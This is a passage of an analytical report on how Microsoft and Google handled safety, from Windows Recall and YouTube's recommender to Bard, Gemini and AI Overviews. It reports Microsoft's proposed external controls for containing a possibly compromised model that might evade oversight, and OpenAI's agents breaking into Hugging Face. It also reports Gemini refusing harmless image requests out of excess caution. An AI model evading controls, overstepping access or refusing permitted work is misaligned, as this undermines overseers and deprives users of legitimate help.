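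These changes addressed the main criticisms of the first design, but they didn't satisfy everyone. The University of Pennsylvania strongly urged administrators to disable Recall, citing "substantial and unacceptable security, legality, and privacy challenges". In March 2026, Hagenah reported another weakness to Microsoft. His new tool waits for the user to unlock Recall and then collects the data that Windows has decrypted, so it doesn't have to break the encryption. It can get some recent pictures even if the user doesn't unlock Recall, according to Windows Central's *Why this Windows Recall feature raises real security questions*.

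Microsoft ruled in April that this was not a vulnerability. iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability* reports the company's argument that the tool operates within Recall's documented design, since it has to run on the computer as the logged-in user. PC Gamer's *Cybersecurity experts raise the alarm over Windows Recall again* suggests that a full fix might mean rebuilding the foundations of Windows. Microsoft's position is defensible, because programs on a PC can usually read much of what their user can read. But few other programs keep such a complete history in one place, so that access does more damage here. The second dispute was also much narrower than the first, which was about unencrypted files.

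### Agents and the rules for Microsoft's own models

Microsoft next began adding agents to Windows, meaning AI programs that carry out tasks by operating other software. In November 2025 its Windows chief, Pavan Davuluri, said Windows was becoming an "agentic" system, and many users objected. Thubron (2025) reported in *Microsoft exec lashes out at AI skeptics, calls criticism "mind-blowing"* that Microsoft went ahead but released the experimental features first to volunteer testers. According to the blog Manual do Usuário, Microsoft had warned that agents could install malware and expose private data. Both the warning and the small first release were improvements on Recall. But an agent can do more harm than a search tool like Recall, because an attacker who tricks it can make it take actions as well as read data.

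Ten months later, on 14 September 2026, the company published a draft code of conduct for its in-house MAI models. Some of its rules apply old security principles to AI. Models must use only the access that a task requires, accept correction and shutdown, and never hide their actions from auditors. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), customers can adjust a model's behavior but can't override these rules or the bans on helping with weapons, child abuse and other serious harms. If a model can't finish a task without breaking the code, it is supposed to fail the task.

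The draft comes with a plan for testing 15 basic behaviors. In one scenario, a model has to stop a file transfer without deciding on its own to undo the steps already completed. InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that the published examples are synthetic conversations generated with one of Microsoft's models. Such tests can show whether a model gives the right answer to a described situation, but they reveal less about what an agent will do with real files and passwords.

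The code was not in force when Microsoft published it. The company opened the draft to six weeks of public comment, planned a revised version for later in 2026 and expected that version to guide its work from 2027. It said it had not trained any current model on the code. The code would cover only MAI models, so a Copilot user may well get answers from an OpenAI or Anthropic model trained under other rules. It is meant to add to Microsoft's existing general AI standards and its framework for its most advanced models.

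Microsoft had been working on the draft for five or six months, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*, so the project predates two events that might seem to have prompted it. OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called for slower development two days before the draft appeared. If Microsoft adopts the code largely as written, it will have prepared for a problem before its own products have caused a public one.

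Nadella went further in a post on X on 10 October 2026, writing that companies "must assume a model is compromised and contain it from the start" and that an authorized person should always be able to stop a model mid-task. He also called for independent audits, prompt disclosure of serious failures and tamper-proof records of what agents do, as NDTV's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Calls For 'Emergency Brake' On Advanced AI* reports. The controls would run outside the model, so that a faulty or manipulated model could not switch them off.

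Security engineers have long planned for attackers who may already be inside the network, and Nadella applied the same idea to AI. Microsoft had also learned the value of these measures from the Exchange intrusion, when it lacked the logs to work out how the hackers had obtained the key and left a false explanation uncorrected for six months. But Nadella's post was advice to companies that use AI, and The Vanguard USA's *Nadella says AI models need an emergency brake* points out that he announced no product, company policy or regulatory proposal. Microsoft sells other firms' models to business customers, so it would also gain if customers came to value the controls around a model more than the model itself.

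Suleyman made a more personal promise in December 2025. He told Bloomberg that Microsoft would stop developing any system that might escape its control, according to CNews' *Microsoft пообещала прекратить разработку сверхинтеллекта, если он станет угрозой для человечества* (2025), but he gave no test for deciding when a system had reached that point. By June 2026 he was telling Semafor that Microsoft had the resources to "make sure that we do catch up" with its rivals (Semafor's *Microsoft’s AI chief on the greatest game of catchup ever played*). In November 2026 he called AI that improves AI a dangerous capability, but Microsoft had not "hit the brakes" and was putting agents into Windows, according to Abhijith's *Really, really nervous* (2026). This didn't break his promise, since he may think no system has reached the point at which he promised to stop, but the promise had not visibly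 slowed Microsoft's work.

### Neglect, repair or both?

A reader of the board's report in April 2024 could have predicted that Microsoft would announce its next big AI feature in Windows with a security flaw that its own procedures should have caught, that outsiders would expose the flaw, and that the company would then make substantial repairs. All three happened with Recall within a year. Microsoft's record therefore gave reason to expect both neglect and repair.

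Microsoft deserves some credit for its repairs. It took years to fix Outlook and six months to correct its statement about the stolen key, but it pulled Recall from general release within about a month, before the new computers went on sale, so most customers never had the unsafe version. That was much better than in 2001, when worms were already spreading through customers' machines. It was also easier, because withdrawing an unreleased feature takes less work than replacing an identity system that customers use every day. Microsoft had also shortened Bing Chat's conversations soon after the chatbot's hostile replies became news. The company seems to act fastest when a fault is public and easy to fix.

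Commercial pressure explains less of Microsoft's neglect of security than one might expect. It probably mattered with Recall, which Microsoft had tied to a hardware launch. But Microsoft left the old signing key in place more because it feared an outage and had not finished maintenance work, and in 2002 commercial pressure pushed the company toward better security. A forecaster who looked only for rushed launches would have missed the risk from neglected systems.

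The board's comparison with other cloud providers gives some reason to think Microsoft's record differs from its rivals', and it would have justified expecting Microsoft to protect stored data and access less well than Google. The comparison doesn't help predict whether a chatbot will insult people or invent facts, which depends on different staff and different tests. The security record should therefore be a better guide to Microsoft's agents than to Copilot's answers, because an agent's danger depends largely on what it can open, change and send. The record suggests that outside researchers will find an agent in Windows with more access than it needs, and that Microsoft will restrict it soon after the finding becomes widely known. This forecast would be wrong if Microsoft found and fixed such problems first, or if it left a well-publicized one alone.

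## YouTube's recommendations and the changes of 2019

YouTube's recommendations are a good test of how Google treats a successful product that may be doing harm. They account for around 70% of YouTube views, according to Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias*. For years Google tuned them to keep people watching. In January 2019 it began to limit recommendations of some videos that broke none of YouTube's rules. Researchers still disagree about how much harm the recommendations had done by then.

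### Ranking by watch time

When YouTube began building its recommender in 2008, it ranked videos by popularity, so someone who mostly watched cooking videos might see sports and music. Later it relied on clicks, which rewarded misleading titles. YouTube gives the example of a tennis fan who clicks on supposed Wimbledon highlights and finds somebody in a bedroom talking about the match. In 2012 the company added watch time to the ranking and kept the change even though views immediately fell by 20%.

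Google's engineers then rebuilt the system with neural networks and described it in a paper, which is summarized in The Morning Paper's *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016). One network selects a few hundred candidate videos for each user. It turns the user's viewing history, search history and facts such as location into a list of numbers. Each video has a similar list, and training moves a user's list closer to those of the videos the user is likely to watch next. The network then selects the videos whose lists are closest to the user's.

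A second network ranks those candidates by predicted watch time. It learns from videos that YouTube has previously shown to users. Each video a user ignored counts against similar recommendations, and each one a user clicked counts in their favor, with more weight the longer the user watched. Suppose YouTube shows two videos to 100 people each. Ten people click on the first and leave after 30 seconds, for a total of five minutes of viewing. Four click on the second and stay for 20 minutes, for a total of 80 minutes. The second video will rank far higher, although fewer people clicked on it.

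This method works well against clickbait, but it gives the same credit for 20 minutes of a medical lecture as for 20 minutes of false claims about vaccines. Paul Covington, an engineer who co-wrote the paper, told a conference in 2017 that the product division picks the target metric "and then we go and increase it".

YouTube concluded in 2012 that more viewing meant more advertising, and then, under Salar Kamangar, set its product division a target of a billion hours of viewing a day. The site was a third of the way there when Susan Wojcicki took over as chief executive in 2014. She later said the goal had given her technical staff "a North Star". YouTube reached the target in October 2016.

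### Warnings from the staff

In April 2019 Bloomberg published an investigation based on conversations with more than twenty current and recent employees. The Daily Herald ran it in full as *YouTube executives ignored warnings, letting toxic videos run rampant*. Most of the employees spoke anonymously, but Yonatan Zunger, a privacy engineer who left Google in 2016, gave his name. He had proposed that YouTube create a new category for videos that came close to breaking the rules, and leave them up but stop recommending them. The head of YouTube policy rejected the proposal.

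Other employees wanted to track such videos in a spreadsheet or stop recommending those that narrowly avoided the hate speech rules, and got much the same response. In February 2018 a video claiming that survivors of the Parkland school shooting were "crisis actors" reached YouTube's trending page. Policy staff suggested limiting that page to vetted news sources, but management refused. A former employee said fewer than 20 people worked in trust and safety at the end of 2017. YouTube said the team had since grown significantly but gave no number.

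Zunger was proposing a technique that YouTube, by its own account, had already used on other kinds of video. It had kept racy and violent videos out of recommendations since 2011 and had demoted sensational tabloid material in 2015. Misinformation is harder to identify than nudity, which is a fair reason for caution, but YouTube found a way to identify it once it decided to.

Google rejected the charge that it had put growth first. A spokeswoman told Bloomberg that YouTube had spent two years working on its content problems, made more than 30 policy updates in 2018 and used a measure of "responsibility" in its recommendations since 2017. She declined to describe the measure fully. The company also denied that extreme videos were good for business. YouTube has since written that many advertisers avoid borderline videos and demoting tabloid material raised total watch time by 0.5% over two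 and a half months.

One employee's experiment seems to contradict this. Around early 2018 the employee grouped "alt-right" videos into a hypothetical category and found that it ranked with music, sports and gaming for engagement. But a category can have a huge total audience even if its average video does poorly, so the two claims may both be true. If YouTube is right that borderline videos brought in little money, it gave up little revenue by demoting them, and its refusal to do so in 2016 is harder to explain as a commercial decision. Managers may have been reluctant to change a system that was meeting its target, and one former senior manager said that people were too absorbed in their goals to notice much else.

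Google also chose caution in one case. In October 2017 Wojcicki proposed paying video makers based on engagement, even if no advertisements ran on their videos. Sundar Pichai rejected the plan, partly because he feared it would worsen filter bubbles, according to two people familiar with the exchange. Another person said Google shelved it because it would have made payments too complicated.

### How YouTube demotes a video

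YouTube announced on 25 January 2019 that it would reduce recommendations of *borderline content*, its name for videos that come close to breaking its rules, and of videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were phony miracle cures, claims that the earth is flat and blatant falsehoods about the attacks of 11 September 2001. The company expected the change to affect less than 1% of its videos. Users could still find the affected videos through search, and subscribers to a channel might still see them recommended.

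First, people outside the company watch a sample of videos and judge them by published guidelines. They consider whether a video is inaccurate, deceptive or intolerant, and whether it could cause harm. Each video gets up to nine opinions, and doctors advise on medical claims, according to YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*. YouTube combines the judgments into a score and trains a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to predict the score raters would give. The classifier can then assess hundreds of thousands of hours of unrated video a day. If it labels a video borderline, the recommender ranks that video lower, however long people would have watched it.

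Zunger had proposed this at least two years earlier. YouTube first applied the system to a small set of videos in the United States and had extended it to all its markets by March 2021.

### What fell by 70%

In December 2019 YouTube reported that its changes had cut the time Americans spent watching such videos from "non-subscribed recommendations" by an average of 70%. According to a footnote, the company compared a 28-day average from 17 September to 14 October 2019 with the level in January, when it first took action.

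The figure covers only the time Americans spent on videos that YouTube itself had classed as borderline or harmful and that they reached through recommendations for channels they didn't subscribe to. It leaves out viewing by subscribers, viewing that began with a search or a link from another site, and bad videos the classifier missed. It also doesn't show how many people stopped watching such videos or whether anyone's opinions changed.

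YouTube didn't publish the number of hours behind the 70% figure, so outsiders can't work out how much total viewing of borderline videos fell. If recommendations of channels that viewers didn't subscribe to had supplied 40 of every 100 hours of that viewing, a 70% cut would remove 28 hours and leave 72, assuming nothing else changed. If they had supplied only 10 hours, 93 would remain. YouTube later wrote that most views of borderline videos come from sources other than these recommendations.

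The company has not always described the result carefully. A later YouTube leaflet mentions a 70% drop in watch time on "non-subscribed, recommended content", leaving out the word "borderline". Taken literally, this would mean that Americans had stopped most of their viewing of recommended videos from channels they didn't subscribe to. In the same leaflet, YouTube sets a goal of keeping views of non-subscribed, recommended borderline videos below 0.5%. If hours followed the same proportion as views, 0.5% of a billion hours a day would still be five million hours.

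### What outsiders measured

*A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos* (Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid, 2020) came closest to checking the claim. Every day for 15 months, the researchers collected the videos that YouTube suggested after the latest uploads from more than a thousand news and information channels, gathering over 8 million recommendations. They trained a classifier to spot conspiracy theories from transcripts, descriptions and comments. About 78% of the videos it flagged were conspiratorial, and the researchers adjusted their estimates for the errors.

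By their estimate, conspiracy videos made up almost 10% of these recommendations at the end of 2018 and about 3% at the low point in mid-2019. They called YouTube's announcements mostly consistent with this, but their data also suggest that YouTube's January baseline came soon after a peak, which would make any later fall look larger. When they gave more weight to recommendations that appeared beside popular videos, the share rose again after May 2019. By February 2020 it was only 40% below its level when YouTube announced the change.

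YouTube had also acted selectively. Faddoul and colleagues found few recommendations for videos on the three subjects that YouTube had named in January, and none for videos on conspiracy theories about the new coronavirus. Yet YouTube kept recommending videos about QAnon, the theory of a secret cabal inside the US government, even though the FBI had linked QAnon to a risk of violence. Ten channels that had supplied more than a fifth of the conspiratorial recommendations almost vanished from them, while the share from five others, including Fox News and the Science Channel, rose from under 0.5% to a quarter. The researchers concluded that YouTube had the technical ability to detect these subjects and that choosing what to demote was mainly a question of policy.

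They used no accounts, so they couldn't see what YouTube recommended to people who had watched such videos before. *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019) has the same limitation. It examined 330,925 videos from 349 channels and more than 72 million comments. It sorted political channels into the white supremacist alt-right and two milder groups, the "Alt-lite" and the "Intellectual Dark Web", and tracked their commenters over the years. Roughly 40% of those who commented on alt-right videos in 2018 had earlier commented only on the milder groups. The equivalent share for people who had started with mainstream media channels never exceeded 6%.

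This is good evidence that people moved toward extreme channels, but it can't show that recommendations moved them. To test the recommender, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues simulated users who followed suggestions at random for five steps. Starting from an alt-lite channel, about one in 25 came across an alt-right channel through YouTube's list of related channels, compared with about one in 2,000 through recommended videos. The researchers collected these recommendations between May and July 2019, after YouTube had begun its changes, whereas most of the comments were older. The link between recommendations and extreme channels could therefore have been stronger in 2016.

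Demotion also seems to have had some effect outside YouTube. Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues (2021), in *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms*, counted links to YouTube videos on Twitter and Reddit in the eight months around the announcement. They compared sharing after the announcement with a projection of the earlier trend. Sharing of known conspiracy videos declined on both sites, but Reddit users shared more of the other videos from channels that specialized in conspiracies. YouTube wouldn't identify the videos it had demoted, so the researchers had to infer which ones they were.

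### Real viewers and automated accounts

*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) draws on data from 1,181 Americans who installed a browser extension that recorded what YouTube recommended and what they watched between July and December 2020. Only 3% of participants who didn't subscribe to an "alternative" or extremist channel watched a video from one after YouTube recommended it. Most views of these channels came from a small group who had scored high on hostility toward women or Black people in surveys, and who often subscribed to the channels or followed links from other sites.

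The study supports YouTube's claim that by 2020 such recommendations rarely reached new viewers. It also shows that subscribers, whom the 70% figure leaves out, were an important part of the audience and that YouTube kept recommending these channels to them. Chen and colleagues consider their result a lower bound and say the people most open to extremism may have become extremists before 2019. Even 3% could be several million people in the United States, where about 247 million use the site, according to Popular Science's *YouTube's extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow*.

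Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tried to separate the recommender's influence from the viewer's taste. They took the viewing histories of 125 real people, most of whom watched far-right videos, and gave each history to four automated accounts. All four watched the same 60 videos, then one continued with what the person had watched next while the others chose from YouTube's suggestions by fixed rules, such as always playing the top one. The accounts that followed the suggestions ended up with less partisan videos on average, and the gap was widest for the heaviest far-right viewers. When accounts switched to moderate videos, far-right suggestions had nearly disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 videos, though some remained on the homepage.

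That is strong evidence that YouTube was not pushing its most partisan viewers further to the right in 2023. But the method takes each person's history as the starting point, so it does not distinguish a person's own taste from any taste that earlier recommendations had helped to form.

### Why the studies disagree

Researchers disagree partly because they compare YouTube's recommendations with different things. A man might watch ten far-right videos in an evening if he chose them all himself, but six far-right videos and four about football if he followed YouTube's suggestions. A researcher who records only the suggestions would correctly report that YouTube recommends a lot of extremism to him. Hosseinmardi and colleagues would compare the suggestions with his own choices and report, also correctly, that YouTube moderates his viewing.

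*YouTube, The Great Radicalizer* (2022) argues that tests using accounts with no viewing history probably underestimate the problem, because the software has no preferences to reinforce. The audit therefore used automated accounts that had been given a viewing history. Yet its journal version, *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, reports only a slight drift. Very right-wing accounts got very partisan suggestions from the start, and the average suggested video moved only from 0.77 to 0.79 as they followed the recommendations, on a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right).

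Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built an imitation of YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people. In three of them, some participants got suggestions that mostly agreed with the last video they had watched, while others got an even mix. The slanted suggestions changed what people watched but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. This doesn't rule out effects on a few vulnerable people, or effects from years of viewing, since each session lasted no more than half an hour.

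The disagreement about the years before 2019 can't be settled, because nearly all the good data come from later and nobody outside Google can run the old recommender again. The studies make it unlikely that YouTube was radicalizing large numbers of ordinary viewers after the changes. They don't show whether it did so earlier, when the company was pursuing a billion hours of daily watch time, or how much the changes explain the later findings.

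### A forecast for Google's AI products

Google's conduct is easier to judge than the harm, because judging it doesn't require knowing how many people the videos persuaded. Employees described a problem and proposed a workable remedy. Managers rejected it while the site was growing, adopted it after two years of bad publicity, and announced results that outsiders couldn't reproduce.

From this record, an observer at the end of 2022 could have forecast that Google would release a generative AI product despite warnings from its own staff, fix its faults only after outsiders had made them embarrassing, and then announce an improvement using a measure that only Google could calculate. The forecast would be wrong if Google delayed a product because of such warnings, or gave independent researchers the data to check its claims. Much of the forecast would also fit Microsoft, which fixed Outlook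 only after years of public humiliation.

The pattern that Faddoul and colleagues found in the demotions leads to a more distinctive prediction, that Google would keep the product running, fix faults in the subjects that had made headlines and leave similar faults in less publicized ones. Microsoft, by contrast, had withdrawn Tay altogether.

In 2022, there was less reason to expect Google to reverse its corrections. The partial rebound in conspiracy recommendations could have come from YouTube relaxing its standards or from video makers learning to avoid the classifier. YouTube has since stopped removing false claims of widespread fraud in past US presidential elections. Following pressure from Republicans in Congress, it also offered a way to return to creators it had banned under rules that no longer exist. Both steps concerned removal, not recommendations, and both came after Google had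 released its first chatbot. They are evidence about how long Google's promises last, but a forecaster in 2022 couldn't have used them.

Anyone using YouTube's record to forecast how Google would handle generative AI would also have had to decide whose habits that record showed. Wojcicki and her deputies made most of the decisions about recommendations, but they didn't run Google's AI work. Pichai was responsible for both, and in the one disputed case where Bloomberg describes his role, he stopped a plan that would have rewarded engagement.

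## Google's launches of Bard, Gemini images and AI Overviews

Google opened its first chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023, about four years after YouTube began demoting borderline videos. In February 2024 Google let the same chatbot generate pictures of people, and in May 2024 it began putting AI-written answers above its search results. Google staff had described Bard's faults before the launch, while the public exposed the faults in the other two products.

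### Bard

Google hurried to respond after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By December its leaders had declared a "code red", and in February 2023 they began announcing generative AI products, including Bard. Bloomberg's account of the launch draws on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers. Insurance Journal published it in full as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023).

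Google scored products on several kinds of readiness before releasing them. In December Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told the group responsible for upholding the company's AI principles that it might have to compromise on some of these scores. Child safety still had to reach 100%, but she thought 80 or 85% might be enough for fairness, Google's term for reducing bias.

Employees who tried Bard before the launch were often scathing. One called it "a pathological liar". Another found that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and a third thought its scuba diving answers could kill people. In February an employee posted a message begging the company not to launch. Nearly 7,000 colleagues viewed it, and many of them agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong.

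In March, members of Gennai's team said in a risk evaluation that Bard wasn't ready because it could cause harm. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that she overruled the evaluation. Gennai said that she added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders, who approved a limited, experimental launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers. The accounts differ on who made the decision, but in both, Google launched Bard knowing that its reviewers had objected.

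Google did not withdraw Bard. It called Bard an "experiment", and employees said their leaders hoped the public would forgive its shortcomings if it was described that way. Some people at the company thought the safety checks were sufficient and that Bard was safer than its competitors. They may have been right, since every chatbot of the time confidently stated falsehoods. Google renamed the chatbot Gemini on 8 February 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google apologizes over Gemini image generation inaccuracies* (2024).

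### Gemini's pictures of people

At about the time Google renamed Bard as Gemini, it added image generation using a model called Imagen 2. Within three weeks, users were sharing pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and complaining that Gemini would not draw white people, Gizmodo (2024) reported. Google stopped the chatbot from making any pictures of people on Thursday 22 February, the same week the images went viral, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

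The next day, Raghavan (2024), the senior vice president in charge of Search, explained the fault in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world. An unspecific request for a picture of football players leaves their ethnicity open, so a varied group is a reasonable answer. A request for a Viking leaves it less open, because history limits who the person could have been. Google's tuning made no exception for such cases, so the model varied the people anyway.

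The refusals came from a separate fault. Over time the model had become much more cautious than Google intended, and it treated some harmless requests as sensitive. Together the two faults looked like a policy, because Gemini might show somebody of another ethnicity when a user asked for a historical European, and might then refuse a request for a white person. Raghavan denied that Google had wanted the model to refuse pictures of any group.

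His post lists the dangers Google had prepared for, such as violent or sexually explicit pictures and depictions of real people, but it describes no tests on historical subjects. A tester could have exposed Gemini's errors with a one-line request, whereas Bing Chat's hostility usually took a long or argumentative conversation to bring out. Sundar Pichai seems to have recognized that the launch process was partly to blame. In a note to staff that Michigan Public (2024) quoted, he called the responses "completely unacceptable" and promised structural changes, better launch procedures and more testing by people trying to make the product fail.

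Raghavan wrote that Google would improve the feature significantly and test it extensively before bringing it back, but he set no date and named no standard it had to meet. He also declined to promise that Gemini would stop producing embarrassing or offensive results, promising only that Google would act "whenever we identify an issue". He advised people to use Google Search rather than Gemini for reliable information about current events.

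### AI Overviews

Less than three months later, on 14 May 2024, Google announced AI Overviews, which put text generated by Gemini at the top of Search. The announcement followed a year-long public experiment. The feature was to reach hundreds of millions of Americans within about a week and more than a billion people by the end of the year, according to Search Engine Land's *Google rolls out AI Overviews in US with more countries coming soon*. Unlike Bard, which people had to visit, AI Overviews appeared in ordinary searches whether or not users wanted them.

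Public accounts suggest that Google tested AI Overviews more thoroughly than Gemini's image feature. Google said in its 30 May post, *AI Overviews*, that it had asked testers to try to provoke bad answers, evaluated samples of typical searches and tried the feature on a share of real traffic. It had apparently also become more selective about when to show the summaries during the experiment, since 9to5Google (2024) noticed that they appeared less often at launch than a year earlier. There is no public record of staff objections like those about Bard.

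Within days, people were sharing answers that recommended eating rocks or using glue to make cheese stick to pizza. These errors came from the way the product combines search with a language model. Google's ranking system finds pages relevant to a question, and a version of Gemini writes an answer from them and adds links. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, should reduce made-up answers because the model can draw on the pages and doesn't have to rely on what it learned in training.

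But the answer can be no better than the pages it draws on. Hardly anyone had asked Google how many rocks to eat or written seriously about it. A maker of geological software had, however, republished a satirical piece on the subject on its own site. With almost nothing else available, the system retrieved that page, and the model restated its contents in the neutral tone of a search answer. A person reading the original might have noticed the joke from its style or from where it first appeared, but the summary left out those signs. Because the answer matched its source, a test that only compared the two would not have caught the error. The glue advice came from a discussion forum post whose writer had been joking or trolling.

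Google kept AI Overviews running but restricted them. Sixteen days after the announcement, it said it had made more than a dozen technical changes. It had improved its detection of nonsensical questions so that it wouldn't show summaries for them, and had limited the use of satire. It had also restricted the use of forum posts and similar material in answers that could mislead people, and stopped showing summaries for some kinds of search where they hadn't been helpful. It was already trying not to show summaries for hard news, and it had added further restrictions on when they appeared for health searches. Google said the changes covered broad groups of searches and that it didn't "simply 'fix' queries one by one".

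The company also said that many of the worst screenshots were fake, including some about depression and smoking during pregnancy. It reported that summaries broke its content policies on fewer than one in every 7 million distinct searches that produced one. That figure covers harmful, obscene or otherwise prohibited answers, so it would not include false but innocuous ones. Google said the summaries were about as accurate as featured snippets, the extracts it had long shown above its results, but gave no accuracy rate for either. As with YouTube's 70% reduction, outsiders could not reproduce the policy-violation figure.

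### Health answers in 2026

The restrictions on health did not prevent serious errors. In January 2026 the Guardian reported that AI Overviews had told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Experts said this was the opposite of the right advice and could raise patients' risk of dying, according to *Google AI Overviews put people at risk of harm* (2026). Another summary gave normal ranges for liver blood tests without accounting for age, sex or medical history, so people with liver disease might have thought they were healthy. Google replied that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots" and that the vast majority of its summaries were accurate.

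By 11 January, little more than a week after the first report, Google had removed some of the summaries. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google Pulls AI Health Summaries After Concerns over Misleading Information* noted that the exact searches the Guardian had named no longer produced the summaries, but slightly reworded ones still could. Google would not discuss individual removals. From outside, it looks very much as if Google was fixing queries one by one.

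Google had used a similar remedy in its Photos service, which in 2015 labeled pictures of a Black software developer and his friend as "gorillas". Three years later, according to Insurance Journal, the company said it had erased all results for that word and for "chimp" and "monkey" without repairing the underlying technology. YouTube had also applied its demotions most heavily to subjects in the news. The liver tests therefore fit fairly well with the prediction that Google would correct the publicized faults and leave similar ones in place.

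A 2026 audit gives a better idea of how common the errors are. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 popular searches in March and April and split the resulting summaries into 98,020 claims. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of them. About 4% of all claims conflicted with those pages, and for another 7% the researchers found nothing on the point in the text they could retrieve. Google's assertion that the summaries generally don't make things up is true of most claims, but the product has more than 2 billion users, so the exceptions are common.

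For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September. For each question, they had a list of points that doctors had said a good answer should include or avoid. In 2,065 cases, the doctors had named a specific false or dangerous claim and Google produced a summary; 22.2% of these summaries made at least one such claim. Another language model graded the summaries, and the questions were longer than most searches, though a check on the shorter ones led to the same main conclusions. The summaries did much better in emergencies, telling people to get care with the right urgency 94.9% of the time.

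Google also showed little sign in the audit of limiting summaries on medical subjects. A summary appeared for 96.4% of the questions. Summaries on the riskiest topics were the most likely to cite no source (17.6%, compared with 6.4% for the least risky topics). Health searches by the general public may produce summaries less often, because many people type only a word or two, and Xu and colleagues found that full questions were far more likely to get one.

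Waiting for the public to report faults works poorly for answers of this kind. Anyone can see that eating rocks is bad advice, and people enjoy sharing it. But a patient who reads a plausible but wrong explanation of her blood test probably won't recognize the error, and if it harms her, nobody may connect the harm to a search. In *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, Menczer (2026) argues that no record of such harm exists outside the company and that independent researchers can't measure it. The Guardian found its examples only because charities and medical professionals had raised concerns.

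### Gemini 3.5 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon

Google held back two models in 2026. The delay to one of them, Gemini 3.5 Pro, is little evidence that the company had become more cautious about safety, because the reported reason was performance. Pichai had promised the model for June, but Google missed that date and cancelled the release in September. According to CNA's *Google Gemini launch delayed as tech falls short of internal goals*, Google was trying to improve the model's abilities, particularly in coding, and a change to its training data had produced disappointing results. Rivalry with OpenAI had hurried the release of Bard, but it may have held back Gemini 3.5 Pro, since a flagship model that performs worse than its competitors has little value.

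Gemini 4 Argon is better evidence of caution, because Google restricted it before it had caused a public failure. Google announced the model on 30 September 2026 and at first gave it only to vetted cybersecurity specialists, since a model that finds flaws in software can help attackers as well as defenders. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, wrote that releasing such abilities safely "requires a phased approach". Google planned to use the early testers' feedback to strengthen the safeguards, and it joined a voluntary US government pre-release access scheme, according to BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*.

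The restriction lasted 13 days. CNA's *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses* reported that Google released Argon to developers, businesses and paying subscribers on 13 October. The public version was supposed to refuse requests that would help with cyberattacks, while approved defenders could use a version without those limits. Google had said from the start that it wanted a wider release "as soon as possible", according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Adds Gemini 4 Argon To AI Mode*, but it had published no criteria for deciding when the model would be ready. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, was uneasy that the model card said only that the results of hostile testing had "satisfied required launch thresholds", though he praised Google for publishing a 217-page safety report.

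Google was also following its competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic had already limited access to their most capable models, and the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was public knowledge. Google may have learned from another company's public failure rather than its own. But all three leading developers took this precaution within a few months, so it is weak evidence about the effect of Google's history.

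### How the launches compare with YouTube

Managers at YouTube rejected a proposal to stop recommending borderline videos, and Google's leaders launched Bard over a team's written objection. In both cases, they went ahead after employees had identified the problem. Gemini's image feature and AI Overviews resemble YouTube in another way, as Google corrected them only after outsiders had publicized their faults. No staff warnings about either launch have become public, so of the three products, only Bard is known to have repeated YouTube's pattern of overruling employees.

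Google acted much faster on its AI products than on YouTube. YouTube took at least two years to adopt an idea its managers had turned down, whereas Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people within a week of the outcry and changed AI Overviews in about two weeks. One reason is that Gemini's mistakes were Google's own work, while YouTube could treat a bad video as somebody else's speech. Gemini's mistakes were also easy to demonstrate with a screenshot, whereas researchers needed months of data collection to show what YouTube was recommending.

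Google's response probably also depended on how much it would lose by switching a feature off. It could stop Gemini from generating pictures of people without losing much, but recommendations supplied most of YouTube's viewing. AI Overviews, which Google regarded as central to the future of Search, stayed on throughout. Microsoft acted similarly when it withdrew Tay, an experiment, but kept Bing Chat running with shorter conversations. So Google was not unusual in responding quickly to an embarrassing fault that was easy to fix.

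The pressures behind the failures also differed. YouTube's managers were pursuing a long-held target for viewing. With Bard, Google feared losing to OpenAI and released a product that its own reviewers thought was unfinished. Someone who had studied only YouTube would have expected trouble in Google's established products, not in a rushed launch. By 2026, however, AI Overviews was itself an established product, with known faults that Google corrected selectively. Google's handling of the health summaries looks more like its handling of YouTube before 2019 than the launches of 2023 and 2024 do.

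YouTube may also be the wrong part of Google to study. Raghavan's division ran both Search and the Gemini app in early 2024, and Search had a much stricter record on health, with ranking rules that favored universities, hospitals and public agencies. A forecaster relying on that record would have expected AI Overviews to be unusually careful with medical sources, but Agnoli and colleagues found that the summaries relied more on commercial health sites than the ordinary results did, and that their sources scored slightly lower on four of six measures of credibility. The division's good record on health therefore did not fully carry over to its AI product. Across general searches, however, Xu and colleagues found that the websites cited were more credible than the rest of the first page.

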